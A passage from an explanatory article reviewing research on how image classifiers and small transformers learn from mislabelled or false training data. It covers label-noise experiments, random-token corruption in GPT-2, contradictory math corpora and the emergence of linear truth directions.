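Real mislabeling is rarely uniform, since people confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than with a 0. Rolnick and colleagues tested the effect of uneven errors on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. For each digit, they gradually made one wrong label more common, until it was as frequent as the right one. In separate versions, that wrong label was the digit a network most often confuses with the right one, the digit it least often confuses with the right one, or a digit chosen at random.

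Most labels were wrong throughout the test, but the networks stayed about as accurate as they were under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Which digit was favored made little difference.

Liu and Jin went further by making all the errors within each class the same. In CIFAR-10, they changed each wrong label to the next class in the list, so every mislabeled airplane was labeled an automobile.

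| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy, random errors | CIFAR-10 accuracy, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 9.1% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| 23.1% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33.3% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

When up to a third of the labels were wrong, it made almost no difference whether the errors were consistent. When half were wrong, consistent errors made accuracy collapse, because airplanes were labeled "automobile" as often as "airplane" and the training data gave the network no reason to prefer either. Liu and Jin describe consistent errors as a competing signal that averaging cannot cancel. That is true at every noise level, but accuracy collapses only once the competing signal is as strong as the correct one. Consistent label errors are the image equivalent of coherent errors in text, though a rule that shifts each label to the next class is far simpler than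 most false stories.

### Random tokens in place of random labels

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and Jin trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced some of the tokens it had to predict with random tokens from its 50,257-token vocabulary. When they replaced half of them, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, and they call the model remarkably resilient.

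Frequency matching predicts almost exactly this rise. If a fraction e of the targets is random, a model that matches the frequencies keeps only 1 − e of its former probability for the real continuations and spreads the rest thinly over the vocabulary. Its loss on clean text rises by −ln(1 − e), which is 0.69 at e = 0.5. The measured rise was 0.72. In a second set of runs, Liu and Jin kept the number of training steps fixed, so the noise also took the place of clean text:

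| Random targets | Rise in loss predicted by frequency matching | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23.1% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33.3% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The model learned the language almost as well as before, but it also learned that half of all tokens were noise. Nothing in the result suggests that it discounted the noise because the noise was wrong.

Training failed to converge at the normal batch size when a third or more of the targets were corrupted. Liu and Jin had to double the batch size when one third were corrupted and multiply it by twelve when half were. This is consistent with the explanation Rolnick and colleagues gave for images.

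In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They added random tokens to part of the training mixture for Meta's Llama 4 and trained each configuration 20 times from different random starts. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose at least 0.5 above its previous minimum and stayed there for 600 steps. No runs diverged on clean text. Among runs of the 540-million-parameter model, none diverged at 30% noise and all diverged at 70%.

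That range depends on the model's depth and the type of noise. Deeper models failed more easily, and one with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Drawing the noise from just five tokens caused more failures than drawing it from the whole vocabulary, though whether those five were common or rare made no difference. Ru and colleagues had reported in 2025 that random tokens caused no divergence, but they drew theirs from the full vocabulary. Inserting noise between the real tokens was also worse than overwriting them.

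Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to unusually large attention scores, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. A standard adjustment called QK-layernorm, which rescales the quantities behind those scores, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise. The failures were therefore a fixable problem of numerical stability. We can learn little about truth from them, since a model whose training diverges gets worse at predicting text of every kind. In the runs that stayed stable, a higher share of noise still led to a higher loss on the clean tokens.

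### Why a false sentence is different from a corrupted token

When half of GPT-2's targets were random, the errors were spread over tens of thousands of tokens, almost all of them absurd in context. Each wrong token received only about 0.001% of the probability, so nearly any sensible continuation could be more probable. In contrast, someone who writes a false sentence about the capital of Australia is likely to name Sydney, a grammatical and plausible error that other people also make. Such an error may have only one or two plausible alternatives, so it is closer to the consistent mislabeling that cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 41%.

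Liu and Jin also tested more natural errors. They trained translation and summarization models on data in which up to half of the target texts came from a partly trained model, which produced poor translations and inaccurate summaries. When half of the targets came from that model, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarization. They argue that summarization suffered less because the long source articles gave the model more information to overcome the bad targets, though the two tasks differ in many other ways. Both tasks also provide a correct source text, an advantage a model lacks when it has to recall a fact from training.

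Random corruption also spreads evenly, so every fact has the same local share of noise, whereas false statements collect on particular subjects. Learning a few hundred false facts would barely raise a model's loss on clean text, because most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on those facts. In the GPT-2 experiment, Liu and Jin corrupted only the tokens to be predicted and left the preceding text clean. In a real document, a false sentence becomes context for later sentences, which may build on it.

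The image results also depend on pooling evidence across examples. A clean label on one handwritten 7 helps the network recognize other 7s, so 2,000 clean labels amount to about 200 for each digit. An arbitrary fact such as a birthday has to be learned from passages about that fact alone. Suppose 101 passages answer a question with ten possible answers, in the same proportions as the MNIST labels. On average 11 passages give the right answer and 10 give each wrong one, but chance moves each count up or down by about 3, so at least one of the nine wrong answers will usually appear more often than the right one. A language model would therefore be wrong about most facts of this kind at a share of falsehood that still let an image classifier reach 91% accuracy.

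## Small transformers trained on right and wrong mathematics

A wrong answer to a multiplication problem is a specific, plausible piece of text, like a wrong birthday. But one rule gives the right answer to every multiplication problem, so a model can pool evidence across problems, as an image classifier does across pictures of the same digit. Krestnikov trained small language models on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions to test whether the models would favour the correct ones. The first version of the paper reported a strong preference for correct solutions, which was stronger in larger models. The latest version uses a stricter measure, finds a much weaker preference and withdraws several of the earlier claims.

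### A corpus with two solutions to every problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. Every problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and the corpus contains nothing else, so the local false share (among solutions to each problem) and the corpus false share are both 50%. Nothing before a solution indicates whether it will be right, unlike in arithmetic data written by agents who are consistently truthful or untruthful.

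In one version of the corpus the errors are random, so a step in the solution has an arbitrary wrong value. In another the errors are coherent, and every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. One rule multiplies a by b − 1 instead of b, so 10 × 5 always comes to 40. Another drops terms from derivatives. Krestnikov built a second corpus in which each problem appears only once, half of them with right solutions and half with wrong ones.

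Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, from scratch. The four main sizes have 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, all smaller than GPT-2. These models trained for 5,000 steps, and their performance levelled off by about step 4,000. Later runs used models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, and the paper documents more than 500 runs.

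### How a model can win every comparison without preferring the truth

The first version of the paper relied on pair accuracy, which measures how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. With random errors, pair accuracy rose from 65% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest. With coherent errors, it stayed between 44% and 51%. Larger models seemed better at finding the truth, as long as the errors didn't agree with each other.

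But a model that only matches frequencies can produce the same pattern, because the wrong answers split their half of the probability. With ten equally common wrong answers, the correct one has a probability of 50% and each wrong one has 5%, so pair accuracy is 100%. Yet the model would still be wrong half the time if it sampled its answers from these probabilities.

The latest version therefore uses the aggregate share, which compares the correct solution with all the wrong ones together:

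aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₘ)]

The sum covers the possible wrong solutions to the problem, which the experimenter has to list in advance. When half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, frequency matching gives an aggregate share of exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions divide the other half. This is the null value, and only a share above it is evidence that the model favours the truth. The following table shows both measures for a model that matches frequencies perfectly:

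| Correct solutions in the corpus | Different wrong answers | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% | tie | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 9% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, nine out of ten solutions are false and the correct answer still wins every comparison. It only has to be more common than any other single answer. The same condition is enough for image classifiers to learn from mostly wrong labels.

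Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that a model may divide the probability of a correct answer between two wordings, such as "computer" and "PC". A wrong answer with only one wording can then outrank both. The mathematics experiments have the opposite distortion, because the wrong answers divide the probability and the correct one looks stronger than it is.

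### Claims that did not survive the new measure

The first version's most revealing experiment, according to Krestnikov, used several false rules for each type of problem instead of one, with a rule chosen at random for each problem. The smallest model's pair accuracy was 47% with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten. In that version, Krestnikov concluded that two competing falsehoods were enough to restore the preference for truth.

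The table above predicts a jump at exactly that point without any such preference. Going from one wrong answer to two reduces each wrong answer's probability from 50% to 25%, so the correct answer goes from tying to winning every time. Real models don't match frequencies perfectly, so their pair accuracy rises less abruptly. Krestnikov now reports this experiment as a negative control, which shows how the measure behaves when there may be nothing to find.

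Another early claim was that the preference persisted when only one solution in ten was correct. In that test, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in 67% of pairs, which a re-evaluation lowered to 60%. Neither figure is evidence of a preference if the false solutions differ from each other. Pair accuracy also rose with model size, but this is equally ambiguous, because a larger model could score higher just by learning the frequencies more exactly.

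### What remains of the preference with random errors

On the main corpus with random errors, the 86-million-parameter models gave correct solutions an aggregate share of 59.0% and had a pair accuracy of 87.4%, about 9 and 37 points above the null value of 50%. Even the smaller effect is a departure from frequency matching, because true and false solutions were equally common and the models gave the true ones more probability.

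At the three smaller sizes, the aggregate share showed no preference for the truth. It was 45 points below pair accuracy in the 26-million-parameter model. In the smallest model, it was 53 points below the original pair accuracy of 65%, or roughly 12%. This does not mean that the model preferred errors. In a closely related test, each problem had an average of about eight wrong solutions, and a model that could not tell the correct solution from eight wrong ones would give it a share of 1/9, or 11%.

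The aggregate share therefore tends to be too low for weak models. They give some probability to every plausible wrong solution, including ones they never saw in training, and the measure adds it all up. A small model might have a slight preference for the truth that this measure cannot detect. The result did hold in much larger models, with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, although they were trained on less than half of their corpus.

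The models' own solutions also differed between the two kinds of error. Krestnikov had each model solve 500 problems with greedy decoding and checked the results automatically.

| Parameters | Correct after training with random errors | Correct after training with coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 52.8% | 35.6% |

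Random errors did less damage to the answers at every size, even at sizes where the aggregate share showed no preference for the truth. Frequency matching can explain this too, since greedy decoding returns the true answer more easily when the wrong answers are scattered. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes the same effect in models trained on the work of fallible experts. These models can outperform the experts if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. A model can therefore answer correctly more often after training on random errors, even if it gives true and false solutions the same total probability.

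The averages combine tasks with very different results. After training with random errors, the 86-million-parameter models solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems, 70.4% of the factoring problems and 61.0% of the equations. They solved none of the multi-step arithmetic problems, which require carrying digits correctly through a long calculation. A model that could rank a correct solution above a wrong one could not always produce the correct solution itself.

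### More random errors for every correct solution

Krestnikov also varied K, the number of solutions with random errors per correct solution. A frequency-matching model has an aggregate share of 1/(K + 1), so the null value falls as K rises. The experiment used the 86-million-parameter model, with two runs for each value of K.

| False solutions per correct one | Local false share | Null value | Aggregate share | Aggregate share, solutions of equal length | Pair accuracy |
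|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

The first figure is lower than the 59.0% from the main test because this experiment had to include problems whose solutions overlap with those of other problems.

There is no sign that random errors eroded the preference for truth, up to a local false share of 80%. Pair accuracy falls as errors are added, but the aggregate share falls more slowly than the null value, and the excess grows from 6.3 points to 11.6 and then 16.1. The measured shares imply that each correct solution counted as much as 1.3, 1.6 and 2.3 false ones, or 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8 for solutions of equal length. If the model had only matched frequencies, each correct solution would have counted as much as one false one. Two runs per condition are too few to establish that the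 preference grows.

At that point the correct solution had about 36% of the probability and several wrong ones shared the rest, so greedy decoding could often still return the correct one. Sampling from the model's distribution would give a wrong answer about 64% of the time, compared with 80% if the model only matched the frequencies in its training data. Training in this setting does favor the truth, but far too weakly to filter out the errors.

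### When the errors follow one false rule

With coherent errors, each problem has only one wrong solution, so pair accuracy also has a null value of 50%. The aggregate share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% on the main corpus. Taken at face value, these figures indicate a slight preference for the false rule over the true one.

The likely reason is that the false solutions were shorter, by 0.58 tokens on average. A model calculates the probability of a solution by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token tends to lower the result. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. On the second corpus, where each problem appears once, it was between 49.3% and 49.9%. The models showed essentially no preference either way.

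The balance shifted quickly when the false rule became more common. These results come from the smallest model and the second corpus:

| Solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model favoured the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

The right-hand column counts pairs, not the probability of a false answer. At 60% false, a model that matched frequencies exactly would give each false solution a probability of 60% and each correct one 40%, so it would favour the false solution in every pair. The actual model did so in 72% of pairs because its probabilities varied from problem to problem. Still, a model begins to favour a consistent false rule over the truth at about the point where that rule becomes the majority, which is also where consistent mislabeling made image classifiers collapse.

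The share of wrong solutions among the problems matters more here than their share of the whole corpus. In another experiment, Krestnikov removed the mathematical content from a sample of FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages, and made contradictory problems 8% of the training mixture. Half of the solutions were wrong, so false solutions made up roughly 4% of the corpus. An earlier version of the paper reported a pair accuracy of 46.7% with coherent errors, from one run of a model with about a billion parameters. The accurate text around the problems did not help the model choose between the two rules, presumably because none of it was about how to solve them.

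### Wrong answers that are close to the right one

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) provides some outside evidence that the structure of errors matters. It describes models that learn addition by training on their own answers to increasingly long problems. In one test, the experimenters added artificial errors to those answers and continued training for five more rounds. Replacing answers with random numbers of the same length did less harm than changing some of the last digits by one or leaving digits out.

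These more harmful errors did not follow a consistent false rule, since each altered digit moved up or down at random. But they fell on a few answers close to the correct one. If each of the last three digits moves up or down by one, only eight wrong answers are possible, compared with billions of random numbers of the same length. Errors can therefore be more damaging just because they are concentrated, even if no rule connects them.

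The same models learned their individual mistakes without losing the general method. As training continued, they became less accurate on problems they had already answered wrongly, because each round repeated the mistake. Yet they often went on to solve longer problems correctly, and models tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

### Errors that can be predicted from the problem

The experiment with several false rules did not show whether it matters that the false rule is chosen at random. Krestnikov later tested this using the aggregate share. In one corpus, a problem gave no clue about which false rule its wrong solution would follow. In another, the model could learn to predict the rule from the problem.

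In a model with 474 million parameters, the aggregate share of correct solutions was about 55% when the choice of false rule was random and 43% when it was learnable. Several false rules together can therefore compete with the truth as long as the model can predict when each one applies. They resemble a mistaken theory with different rules for different situations, which leads its believers into many different mistakes that someone who knows the theory can predict.

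The corpora in this comparison differed in other ways, so the learnable choice may not account for the whole 12-point drop. There is also no established reason for the share to fall below 50%. If a predictable set of errors is only as easy to learn as the truth, the share should fall to 50% and no further.

### Does the truth win because it is easier to compress?

Krestnikov proposes that these results arise because training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress. A language model's predictions can be used to compress text. A token given probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a lower log loss on the same text means a smaller file.

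The model itself also takes space to describe. The minimum description length principle says that the best model of a dataset is the one that minimizes the two costs together. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the part of the cost that depends on the choice of model as

L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies. A simple model has the lower total when there are few examples, even if it predicts imperfectly, but with many examples a more complicated model can save enough bits on the data to make up for its longer description.

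A test of the theory used images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as above or below 5, using its shape, its colour or a watermark at the edge of the image. Colour was the simplest clue but unreliable, while the watermarks required memorizing arbitrary patterns. The theory predicts that networks will switch from colour to shape as the number of examples grows and, in another setup, from shape to watermarks. The networks switched clues in the same order as the best compressor would.

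A correct mathematical rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, however many problems it solves. If each wrong solution is one of eight equally likely random errors, specifying which one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or 15,000 bits for 5,000 problems. A coherent false rule is as short as the true one and doesn't require specifying each error separately. With two false rules assigned at random, each wrong solution takes one extra bit to specify which rule it follows. Compression should therefore favor correct answers over random errors, but give them no advantage over coherent errors.

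This argument does not fully explain why a model would assign errors less probability than their share of the data. The model still has to encode the random errors in its training data, and treating them as unlikely only lengthens the code for each one. The second term in Marty and colleagues' formula is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data exactly, which gives errors a total probability of 50% whether they are random or coherent. A preference for truth therefore has to come from the first term or from training that ends before the model reaches the optimum. For example, the model might learn the correct rule well but the distribution of errors only roughly.

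Such a preference could persist because it raises the loss only slightly, so training does little to correct it. If half of the solutions are correct, a model that gives them 59% of the probability has an average loss per solution of 0.710 on the choice between true and false, compared with 0.693 at exactly 50%.

### Two tests that the compression hypothesis failed

One test used false rules of increasing description length. If compression determines how much probability the model gives the truth, that probability should rise as the false rule gets longer. The experiment did not show this, and Krestnikov now presents it as a negative control.

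The first rung was a particular problem for the hypothesis. Its errors followed a single coherent rule, so they should have been able to compete with the truth, yet the model gave more probability to the correct solutions. This was the only coherent rule in the paper to lose to the truth in the ordinary test, and it shows that following one rule is not enough to make a set of errors competitive. Some rules may be harder for a transformer to learn than their length suggests. If so, the number of bits in a written description is the wrong measure of difficulty. But if the hypothesis defined difficulty as whatever the network fails to learn, it would be impossible to test.

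For the other test, Krestnikov measured how well gzip, a common file-compression program, compressed the solutions in nine experimental conditions. The hypothesis predicts higher pair accuracy where the false solutions are harder to compress. The rank correlation between the gzip measure and the smallest model's pair accuracy was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With only nine conditions, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold.

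Even a stronger correlation would have been hard to interpret. Gzip detects repeated strings of characters, not rules of algebra. The outcome measure was also a problem, because pair accuracy rises when errors are split among more answers, and more varied errors are harder to compress. Pair accuracy and the difficulty of compressing the errors could therefore rise together in a model that only matched frequencies. Compression remains a possible explanation for the 59% share, but neither test distinguishes it from other explanations.

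### Checking the answer within the solution

A false rule can be internally consistent and still conflict with other things a model has learned. Krestnikov tested this by adding a check to each solution. After solving an equation, for example, the text substitutes the answer back into it. This leaves no remainder if the solution is correct, but a solution that follows the false rule leaves one that depends on the numbers in the problem and is hard to predict.

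With these checks, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% for ordinary coherent errors. The models with 12 and 86 million parameters favoured it in 64.2% and 60.5% of pairs, respectively. An earlier version of the paper reported that the smallest model's figure fell to 44.3% without the checks, so the checks were responsible for the gain.

It is less clear that the model had learned to disfavour the false rule itself. The comparison covers the whole solution, including the remainder, and hard-to-predict digits lower the probability of any text that contains them. When Krestnikov gave the same models ordinary problems without checks, they favoured the correct solution in only 43.3% of pairs, so what they had learned from the checks did not carry over to the rule.

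In another experiment from the earlier version, some of the false calculations came with an observation that contradicted them, such as a count of 50 items after a calculation that predicted 40. The observations did not help, and pair accuracy on plain problems stayed near 49% even when half of the problems included them. The false rule always underestimated the product by the same factor, so the model could learn the discrepancy as one more rule.

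### Swapping names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov used Wikipedia corpora to test whether the results carry over to ordinary prose. As in the mathematical corpora, half of the text was false, here because names, places or numbers had been swapped. Pair accuracy on 2,000 unseen paragraphs was 70% to 71% when the substitutions were random and 46% to 49% when they followed a consistent scheme such as changing every "France" to "Japan".

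When substitutions were consistent, each paragraph had only one false version, so the result shows that the models did not favour the truth, as with the mathematics. The result for random substitutions has the usual problem that the number of possible false paragraphs is enormous. A frequency-matching model would therefore have a pair accuracy near 100%, so 71% is not evidence of a preference for truth.

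To apply the aggregate share, Krestnikov used paragraphs with only one name to replace and listed every possible replacement, an average of 2,764 per paragraph. As a baseline, he tested models trained on the same Wikipedia text without errors. These models should have given nearly all of the probability to the correct name, but its share was 1.7% in the smallest and 5.6% in the largest. Each wrong name received little probability, but thousands of them added up to far more than the correct one. The models trained on random errors had shares of 1.6% to 4.0%, and the test could not show whether the errors had made any difference.

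The comparison with clean text was more informative for consistent substitutions. Models trained without errors gave the correct name about 70% of the probability, and those trained on the corrupted text gave it about 52%. The estimate is rough because only 25 of the paragraphs had true and false versions of equal length. Even the models trained on clean text knew little about these facts, since they gave a false name almost a third of the probability.

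### How far the results can be generalized

The clearest evidence comes from a single family of formal tasks. Mathematical rules apply to every problem of a type, but most facts about people and places don't follow such general rules. Krestnikov also invented a small world with 50 entities and 15 rules, described in ordinary sentences. With random errors, pair accuracy was only 57.7% in this world, compared with 79.5% in a similar test on mathematical problems. Neither figure measures a preference for truth, but the difference suggests that results from one kind of text can't be assumed to hold for another.

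The main measurement of the aggregate share also used problems from the training corpus, because the null value is known exactly only for those problems. It shows how a model divides probability between solutions it has seen, not whether it would apply the true rule to a new problem. The share depends on the model's architecture too, so a difference of a few points between two types of model may have nothing to do with truth. The code and results are public, but one author designed and ran all of the experiments, and some conditions have only two runs.

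Krestnikov measured the models' answers and the probabilities they assigned to solutions, but did not examine the models' activations. A model that gives a true rule and a false one equal probability might represent them as two separate methods, with no internal feature marking one as true. Or it might have such a feature but not use it, because each method is equally likely to come next.

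## How a truth direction forms when false statements cluster

Keeping track of truth would not have helped Krestnikov's models predict text, because nothing before a solution indicated whether it would be right. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a kind of corpus in which it would help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false statements near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then predict the next statement better, because that one is more likely to be false too. They call this assumption about clustering the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, and they trained small models on artificial text to see whether such clustering is enough to produce a truth direction.

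### A corpus with one hidden bit

Each training example consists of four tokens, x y x′ y′. The first is a subject, such as "the capital of France", and the second is an attribute, such as "Paris". The last two are another randomly chosen subject and its attribute. Every subject x has exactly one correct attribute, g(x).

A hidden bit, T, determines whether an example is reliable. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and both attributes are drawn at random from the full list. The share of false examples is slightly under 1 − ρ, because a random draw is occasionally correct. The local false share is the same for every subject. The errors are random, since no rule connects them, but perfectly clustered, since the two attributes in an example are either both reliable or both random.

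The model can infer T only by comparing the first attribute with what it has already learned about the first subject, because nothing in the wording indicates T.

To see what the model gains by doing so, suppose that it has memorized every correct attribute but ignores the first half of the example. If |A| is the number of attributes in the list, the best it can do is give the correct second attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/|A|, which is frequency matching. For a long list, its average loss on y′ in bits is close to

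H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂|A|

Here H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability ρ. The first term in the formula above is the loss from not knowing whether the example is reliable, and the second is the loss from predicting a random attribute when it isn't.

When a model has inferred T, its loss depends on the value of T. If T is 1, the model predicts the correct attribute with certainty and its loss is zero. If T is 0, it spreads its probability evenly over the list and its loss is log₂|A|. The average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂|A|, so tracking T lowers it by H₂(ρ).

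| Reliable examples (ρ) | Unreliable examples | Bits saved per example by tracking T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

Tracking truth would not help a model predict text in a corpus without errors. It helps more as the share of unreliable examples rises, up to half.

The saving depends on the clustering. Suppose each attribute has its own bit, T for the first and T′ for the second. Knowing the first bit then saves

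H₂(ρ) − H(T′ | T)

where H(T′ | T) is the uncertainty about the second bit that remains once the first is known. If the two bits always agree, nothing remains uncertain and the saving is the full H₂(ρ). If they are independent, the first bit provides no information about the second, so the remaining uncertainty is H₂(ρ) and the saving is zero. A corpus could be half false and still give a model no incentive of this kind. The model could still learn the correct answers if the errors were random, but it would gain nothing by registering that a statement it had just read was false.

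Tracking T would save H₂(ρ) even if the errors were not random, for example if every unreliable example gave "the capital of France" the same wrong attribute. At ρ = 0.5, however, the corpus would then contain two equally common versions of the facts. T would record which version an example followed, but nothing in the data would mark either as true. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this problem by using only random errors and treating the most frequent attribute of each subject as the true one.

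### How one layer checks a statement against memory

The simplest model in the paper has a single attention layer, which averages contributions from all the tokens read so far. Layer normalization then rescales the activation vector to a fixed length. Each token has one coordinate that represents it as an input and another that represents it as the predicted next token. Training adjusts only the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes to the average.

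Ravfogel and colleagues trained this model on 20 subjects with ρ = 0.8 and found a regular pattern in the matrix. A subject subtracts its own reading coordinate and adds the prediction coordinate of its correct attribute. An attribute does the reverse, adding the reading coordinate of the subject it belongs to and subtracting its own prediction coordinate. With "France" and "Italy" standing for the questions about their capitals, and with all weights equal, the contributions are:

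| Statement | From the subject | From the attribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | − France (read) + Paris (predict) | + France (read) − Paris (predict) | 0 |
| France, Rome | − France (read) + Paris (predict) | + Italy (read) − Rome (predict) | Four terms remain |

The model therefore subtracts one attribute from the other to compare the stored attribute with the stated one. The two cancel if the statement is true, but otherwise the difference between them makes the activation vector longer.

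A linear probe cannot use this difference in length directly. The activations for the true statements "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for the false statements "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", because both pairs contain the same four tokens. The probe's scores for the two pairs therefore also have equal sums, so it cannot score both true statements above its cut-off and both false ones below.

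Normalization makes the separation possible. At the first attribute, the activations include one coordinate for the token and one for its position in the sequence, and both equal 1. If all the weights in the value matrix are also 1, a true statement adds nothing, so the squared length of the vector is 2. A false statement adds four terms of size ½, since the layer averages over two tokens, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3. Dividing by the length changes the position coordinate from 1 to 1/√2 (0.71) for the true statement and to 1/√3 (0.58) for the false one. A probe that reads only this coordinate can then separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the one-layer model has a linear separation with normalization but not without it.

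The same residue lowers the model's confidence in its next answer. After a true first statement, the correct second attribute scores well above every other attribute. After a false one such as "France, Rome", the vector is longer, so normalization shrinks all the scores, and the leftover "Paris" term ties with the correct second attribute. The lower confidence improves the prediction, because the second attribute in such an example is random. The best prediction would spread the probability evenly over all attributes, but the model still puts small peaks on "Paris" and the correct second attribute.

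In this mechanism, a representation of truth helps the model predict unreliable text, because the model can lower the probability of a correct answer when the surrounding text is false.

### Memorization first, a truth signal later

A model has to store the correct attributes before it can compare anything with them, and this order appears in the training runs. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a fuller version of the one-layer model, in which training also adjusts the attention pattern and the vectors that represent the tokens. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes, ρ = 0.99 and batches of 128 examples. Throughout training, they fitted linear probes on a balanced set of true and false examples.

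Within about 1,000 batches, the model predicted the correct attribute in more than 99% of reliable examples. In unreliable examples, it also gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1, even after a false first attribute. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the model had trained on nearly a million examples, roughly 9,600 of them unreliable. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute when the first was false. Between about 1,000 and 7,500 batches, the model could recall the facts but had no truth direction, so good recall is not evidence that a model represents truth.

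The cancellation works slightly differently when the token vectors are trainable. Along the main direction in which these vectors vary, a subject's vector becomes roughly the opposite of its correct attribute's vector, so their average is close to zero. The probes still performed at chance before normalization and succeeded after it.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried ρ values of 0.5, 0.65, 0.75, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. A truth direction emerged at every value, but later at higher ones. It formed soonest at ρ = 0.5, when half of the examples were unreliable, as the entropy calculation would suggest, though they have no theory that predicts the exact timing. They report no runs with more than half of the examples unreliable. Even at ρ = 0.5, the correct attribute was about 500 times as common as any particular wrong one, so the model could easily learn which one was right.

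At ρ = 1, where every example is true, no truth signal emerged in the fully trained model. The simpler model with fixed attention did develop one, even though it had never seen a false statement. A proof about its first few training steps shows that almost all of the adjustments that build the cancelling pattern come from true examples, so the pattern can form without false ones. But when training can also adjust the attention, the first statement only interferes with predicting the second, so the model learns to attend to x′ alone and loses the information it would need to detect a mismatch. Including a few false examples in the training data makes that information useful for prediction.

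Size also mattered. The paper measures separation by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results at the second subject, at the end of training with ρ = 0.99:

| Subjects to memorize | 32 activations | 64 activations | 128 activations | 256 activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
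| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The narrowest model never developed the signal, and in the others it weakened as the number of facts grew. The false share was 1% throughout, so a model's capacity can determine whether it separates true from false even when the corpus doesn't change.

A probe's performance also depends on which token position it is applied to. In these one-layer models, the signal appeared mainly at the second subject, where the model uses it to predict the next token. At the first attribute, where a reader would first notice the error, AUC was only between 0.49 and 0.62. In four of five runs, three-layer models computed the signal at the first attribute and copied it to the second subject in a later layer.

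### The same order in simple sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about things like where people were born and which languages they speak. They made false versions by replacing an attribute with another of the same type, such as one language with another. Each training example joined two sentences that were either both true or both false, and 99% of the examples were true. The models had two, five or nine layers and included the feed-forward blocks that ordinary transformers use between attention layers.

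These models also memorized the facts quickly and developed a truth direction later, and their uncertainty then rose on the false examples. By the end of training, the final layer almost perfectly separated true from false sentences about people's occupations or workplaces. All the runs memorized at about the same speed but varied much more in how soon they lowered their confidence after a false sentence.

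Each model learned only one type of fact, so the experiment does not show that a model trained on many subjects would develop one truth direction for all of them, which is the more striking property researchers have reported in large models. For a shared direction to form this way, a false statement about someone's birthplace would have to make the model assign a higher probability to a false statement about a currency in the next sentence.

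### What carries over to large models

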